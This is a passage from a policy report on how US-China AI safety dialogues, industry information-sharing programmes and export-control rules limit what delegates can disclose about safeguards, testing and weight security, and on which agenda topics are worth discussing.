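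IBBIS also has the most independent check, since its committee has no product to protect. Microsoft makes membership decisions "in its sole discretion", so it can act quickly, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. Microsoft also publishes a list of members, which a spy could use to choose companies to break into. The companies that exchange information at the Forum compete with each other, so each has a reason to withhold some.

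Detecting a leak is hard in all three cases. Microsoft identified the culprit in 2012 but has not named one for the SharePoint attacks. One remedy is to give each member a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy reveals its source. This works less well if a member passes on only the idea.

### Could a rival state join?

China could not join the Forum's work on distillation, because the evidence could show the accused Chinese companies how to avoid detection. A separate exchange about criminals or terrorists who misuse AI would be easier to justify. But if an American company warned a Chinese developer about a trick that defeated the safeguards of a model with published weights, the developer could fix only the next version, so sharing the trick might do more harm than good.

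Microsoft's programme already includes companies from a rival state. Its Chinese members get a general description shortly before everyone else does, which suggests that a government could offer the same. From 2003, Microsoft went further and let the Chinese government inspect its source code for backdoors. It has since closed the centres in China where officials could do this, and says nobody had visited one since 2019.

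DNA screening looks the most promising, because an engineered disease could spread to both countries and both have companies that make DNA. The gene synthesis consortium's members have long included GenScript, which has large operations in China, so a warning to the consortium can already reach Chinese industry. Microsoft Research says IBBIS considers an applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose, so in principle a scientist at a Chinese university can apply. The committee would still have to ask what Chinese law might require that scientist to hand over.

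Beijing could ask the same about American members, since American courts and agencies can also order companies to hand over information. Neither government can promise that no participant will ever receive such an order. They could agree to share a flaw only once companies in both countries have a fix, so that a leak would do much less harm.

Expelling a state would also be harder than expelling a company. Microsoft could remove Hangzhou DPTech with a short announcement, but suspending China from an official exchange would be a diplomatic incident, and the US government might hesitate to do it over a suspicion like the one about SharePoint. If limits applied automatically, like Microsoft's rule for countries with reporting laws, neither government would have to prove a leak first.

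## How a dialogue decides what may be said

Organisers choose the agenda and the participants, and those choices settle much of what delegates will reveal. The best-documented example is the track 2 dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It began in October 2019 and had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its participants have described their methods in some detail.

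### From agenda to follow-up

The official talks in Geneva in 2024 went badly partly because the two governments had not agreed on an agenda. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the attempt "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. PBS reported that in their separate summaries afterwards, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained of American restrictions. A vague agenda also makes leaks more likely, because delegates who have to improvise cannot check beforehand what they may say.

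An agenda can give away information. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams took turns writing imaginary crises to discuss. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the differences between the teams' choices showed which dangers each side feared most. This helped the teams understand each other, but a rival might also wonder why a government suddenly wanted to discuss one kind of attack. A standard list of topics would reveal less. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests using the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses.

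Organisers then choose the participants. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives advice for unofficial meetings, based partly on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It recommends that organisers set a guideline against sharing technical specifics and invite people who are likely to follow it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, has also separated participants by role. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), scientists at the 2024 meeting in Venice spent the first half writing a statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. This arrangement keeps people who may know state secrets out of much of the technical discussion.

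Official delegations need technical experts too, because an engineer may notice that an answer is dangerous when a diplomat would not. Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI developers so that nobody accidentally reveals company or national security secrets, though he warns that the companies have their own interests.

Some experts need permission to attend, and Guest and colleagues note that employers may keep staff away if they fear losing technical knowledge to a rival. Xiao adds that researchers worry that merely taking part could cause them political or regulatory trouble or make later travel difficult. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in the Brookings podcast that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of track 2 talks. But a government that can disown a meeting may not have checked what its citizens will say there.

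It is unclear how much governments and employers check participants' remarks in practice. Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, listed the dialogue's ground rules in the Brookings webinar without mentioning any such review. Former American officials must keep the secrets they learned in office, and many have to submit speeches about their old work for approval, but they can't do this with improvised answers. Official delegates get instructions, which governments normally keep confidential, so outsiders rarely learn which subjects are off limits.

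Most unofficial dialogues also restrict attribution. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule because it helps people speak freely. The rule protects the speaker, but a listener who hears about a gap in a customer check can still exploit it without naming the source. A dialogue about safeguards therefore needs a separate rule on what participants may disclose.

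Dialogues differ in how much they publish:

- The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their talks for the first few years.
- The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner held off-the-record talks on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. They then issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists the delegates.
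- Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out four meetings' conclusions without naming a speaker.

Written papers are easier to control than conversation, because a lawyer or employer can check a memo and delete a sentence before it is sent. Before the early Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, each team sent the other memos, including some on how AI systems fail.

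The teams also built a glossary of AI terms. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that government agencies had already published, so they could discuss a sensitive subject without disclosing anything new. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that the accident could have happened to either country. A delegate could then discuss a failure without admitting that it had happened at home.

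After a meeting, participants usually report back to their institutions, and sometimes to officials. In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions, a principle the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on. The teams are proud of this, but the presidents may well have reached the same view without them.

Godek and Elmgren found that American and Chinese officials have sustained dialogues when they met regularly, kept the scope narrow and saw some value in the meetings. Regular meetings also make caution easier, because a delegate who is unsure about a question can promise an answer next time. But a listener can piece together harmful information from remarks in several meetings that were harmless on their own. Each delegation could guard against this by keeping a private record of what it has disclosed and checking new statements against it.

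### Legal limits on both sides

Under American export rules, telling a foreign national in the United States about controlled technology can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the process for making an advanced chip. If an American company needs a licence to send that information to China, its engineer generally needs one to explain it to a visiting Chinese scientist.

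Published information is generally exempt, and so is basic research that scientists intend to publish. A delegate can therefore discuss a public regulation or a paper on a website. But sharing an unpublished detail with 40 people in a closed meeting does not count as publication, so the detail remains subject to the rules.

What may be said also depends on the listener's employer. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that may need a licence to receive even fairly ordinary American technology. In January 2025 it added Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese entities on technical standards. These exemptions help with discussions of shared protocols, which are already among the safer topics.

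Chinese participants face similar limits. China's 2020 Export Control Law covers technical data and treats a Chinese citizen who gives a controlled item to a foreigner as exporting it. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it got out.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, AsiaOne reported that month. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese engineer could probably discuss a published model without much legal risk, but would be wise to consult a lawyer before explaining how an unreleased agent works.

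Information needs to pass both legal review and the bypass test before it is shared, because the two cover different risks. For example, the size of monthly bill that prompts a cloud company to look closely at a customer is probably not controlled technology, but knowing it would help a front company avoid scrutiny. A chipmaking process may need an export licence even though it would not help anyone get past a safeguard.

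### Four items on one agenda

Suppose delegates want to discuss publication norms, customer checks, weight security and pre-release testing. The table shows answers to five questions about each topic. These answers are this report's own judgements, not any government's policy.

| | Publication norms | Customer checks | Weight security | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it public?** | Many policies are, but withheld results are not. | Legal duties and official warning signs are. Companies' settings are not. | General standards are. Most details of a company's defences are not. | Many methods and results are. Dangerous test questions often are not. |
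| **Who is the target?** | Anyone who would misuse a result, perhaps including the partner. | Front companies, including the partner's. | Thieves, including the partner's spies. | Mainly the developer, who might release a dangerous model. |
| **What level of detail is suitable?** | The rule, and how reviewers apply it. | The rule and a general account of the design. | The rule, and designs that work on informed thieves. | The design of the testing process. |
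| **What else could it reveal?** | What a laboratory has discovered. | Who a company's customers are. | That a new model is unusually capable. | What the model can do, and how its developer built it. |
| **Does the partner need more detail?** | No. It can apply the rule to its own research. | Rarely. It can choose its own settings. | Rarely, except when building equipment jointly. | Sometimes, because it cannot repeat a test without the questions. |

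Publication norms are the easiest item. Delegates could begin with an old case such as GPT-2 and explain how they would weigh the value of a similar result against the danger of misuse. Their example should not be a paper that a laboratory is still withholding.

In a discussion of customer checks, a Chinese delegate might ask which warning signs American sellers trust most. The American delegate should decline to answer, explain why, and offer instead to discuss which documents sellers request. That information would help a Chinese company design its own check.

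Weight security needs firmer limits because delegates may want to show that their companies are careful. An American delegate could recommend a published standard but should not say how close a named laboratory is to meeting it. Engineers from both countries designing an inspection device together would need much more detail about the device, but still nothing about the laboratories where inspectors might use it.

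Pre-release testing is the hardest item. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, but not how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that testers feed into models in fields like biology. Guest and Williams add that a full account of how a developer audits a model for misuse might expose the model's design or training data.

Under those limits, the partner can't repeat the most important tests. One country could instead demonstrate the method on something harmless, such as how well a published model helps a beginner through a difficult but safe laboratory procedure. Both countries could run that test and compare scores, then write their dangerous questions separately. Chinese developers may not need much more help than this. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder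 Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

### What the official talks should cover

American writers disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. In a July commentary for Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called for a modest exchange of technical practice. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to share ways of testing models and reducing their risks. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other.

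They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a good example, because each president kept humans in control for his own reasons and neither made it a condition for the other. Their approach also removes one reason to say too much, since a delegate who isn't bargaining doesn't need to offer a secret as a concession. But they want each side to "feel free to share" its approaches and tools for a short list of risks. These include methods for making models do what users intend, some of which would make a rival's models more useful.

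Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May, proposed talks only on extreme risks and set clearer limits on what delegates may share. He rejects loosening American chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the talks, along with Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. Combining their rule against bargaining with Singer's limits on content would protect secrets better than either alone.

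Others want the talks to produce more. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who hopes for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who suggests that the two governments define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. Defining a red line can reveal a lot, because a government would have to explain which actions it considers dangerous and perhaps how it would detect them.

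*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street, supports talks but opposes binding agreements, and it cites two past treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street thinks cheating on an AI treaty would be at least as hard to detect.

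Both examples concern limits on weapons, so they are weak evidence against exchanging advice. R Street itself favours voluntary norms and channels for managing crises. Its argument also does not clearly rule out a written promise about how each government would handle a confidential warning from the other. Such a promise could make delegates more willing to share warnings.

Some former American officials value talks mainly for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said talking was how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", according to Chow. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument for dialogue also gives Chinese delegates a reason to say as little as possible. Chu assumes that Americans would learn more than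 they gave away, but her remarks include no evidence of that.

Chinese scholars have generally preferred less military subjects. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu thought agreement might be more feasible on the social effects of AI than on military security. Researchers at Tsinghua also saw promise in using AI against crime and terrorism, in an article CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*.

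By September 2026, Xiao considered misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation. She suggested voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and a joint working group on testing and incident reports. Her proposals overlap considerably with Singer's, but she puts more weight on the political setting. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She wrote that Washington was then expanding sanctions and export controls even though it wanted to discuss shared risks.

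Xiao, whose views are not necessarily Beijing's, writes that the Chinese government has called for substantive technical talks but has not published a clear agenda, so Americans have proposed many of the topics. This makes it harder to tell whether China wants technical advice, relief from export controls or mainly the standing that comes from being consulted.

### Whether safe topics are worth discussing

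Kimmel's poll gives some reason to think that delegates would still have more than platitudes to discuss after removing everything sensitive. He asked seven former US officials and six people from track 2 talks or AI safety to score each topic from 1 to 5. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable.

The former officials and the track 2 group differed more about what was feasible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk.

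Delegates can safely discuss parts of all these topics. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons required no technical secrets. Governments can agree on how to report flaws in open-source software without describing an unpatched flaw, and they can compare biosecurity rules without discussing how to make a pathogen.

However, Kimmel did not ask about the risk of disclosure, and his groups were tiny. If one of the seven former officials had changed a score from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by about 0.6 points. The poll therefore shows more reliably that experienced people see worthwhile topics than how they rank them.

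Published documents also give delegates plenty to discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of AI risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump repealed the Biden executive order that much of the American evidence rests on, so the overlap may have shrunk since. Where the documents already agree, delegates can also have little new to tell each other.

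The Brookings-Tsinghua memos are a better answer to the sceptic. Meserole said the most useful ones explained how each side thought AI could fail. Some people had argued for deploying military AI quickly, on the grounds that the other country did not understand the dangers and would not take precautions. The memos weakened that argument without describing anyone's defences. This is a participant's own account, and nobody has shown that the memos changed a military decision, but it describes a real benefit that did not depend on secrets.

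Even definitions can be worth discussing. Kimmel warns that when Chinese officials call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreign threats. Two governments could sign a statement containing those words and expect different things from it. They could check whether they agree by asking each other what the phrase would require of a company releasing a new model, without describing any safeguards.
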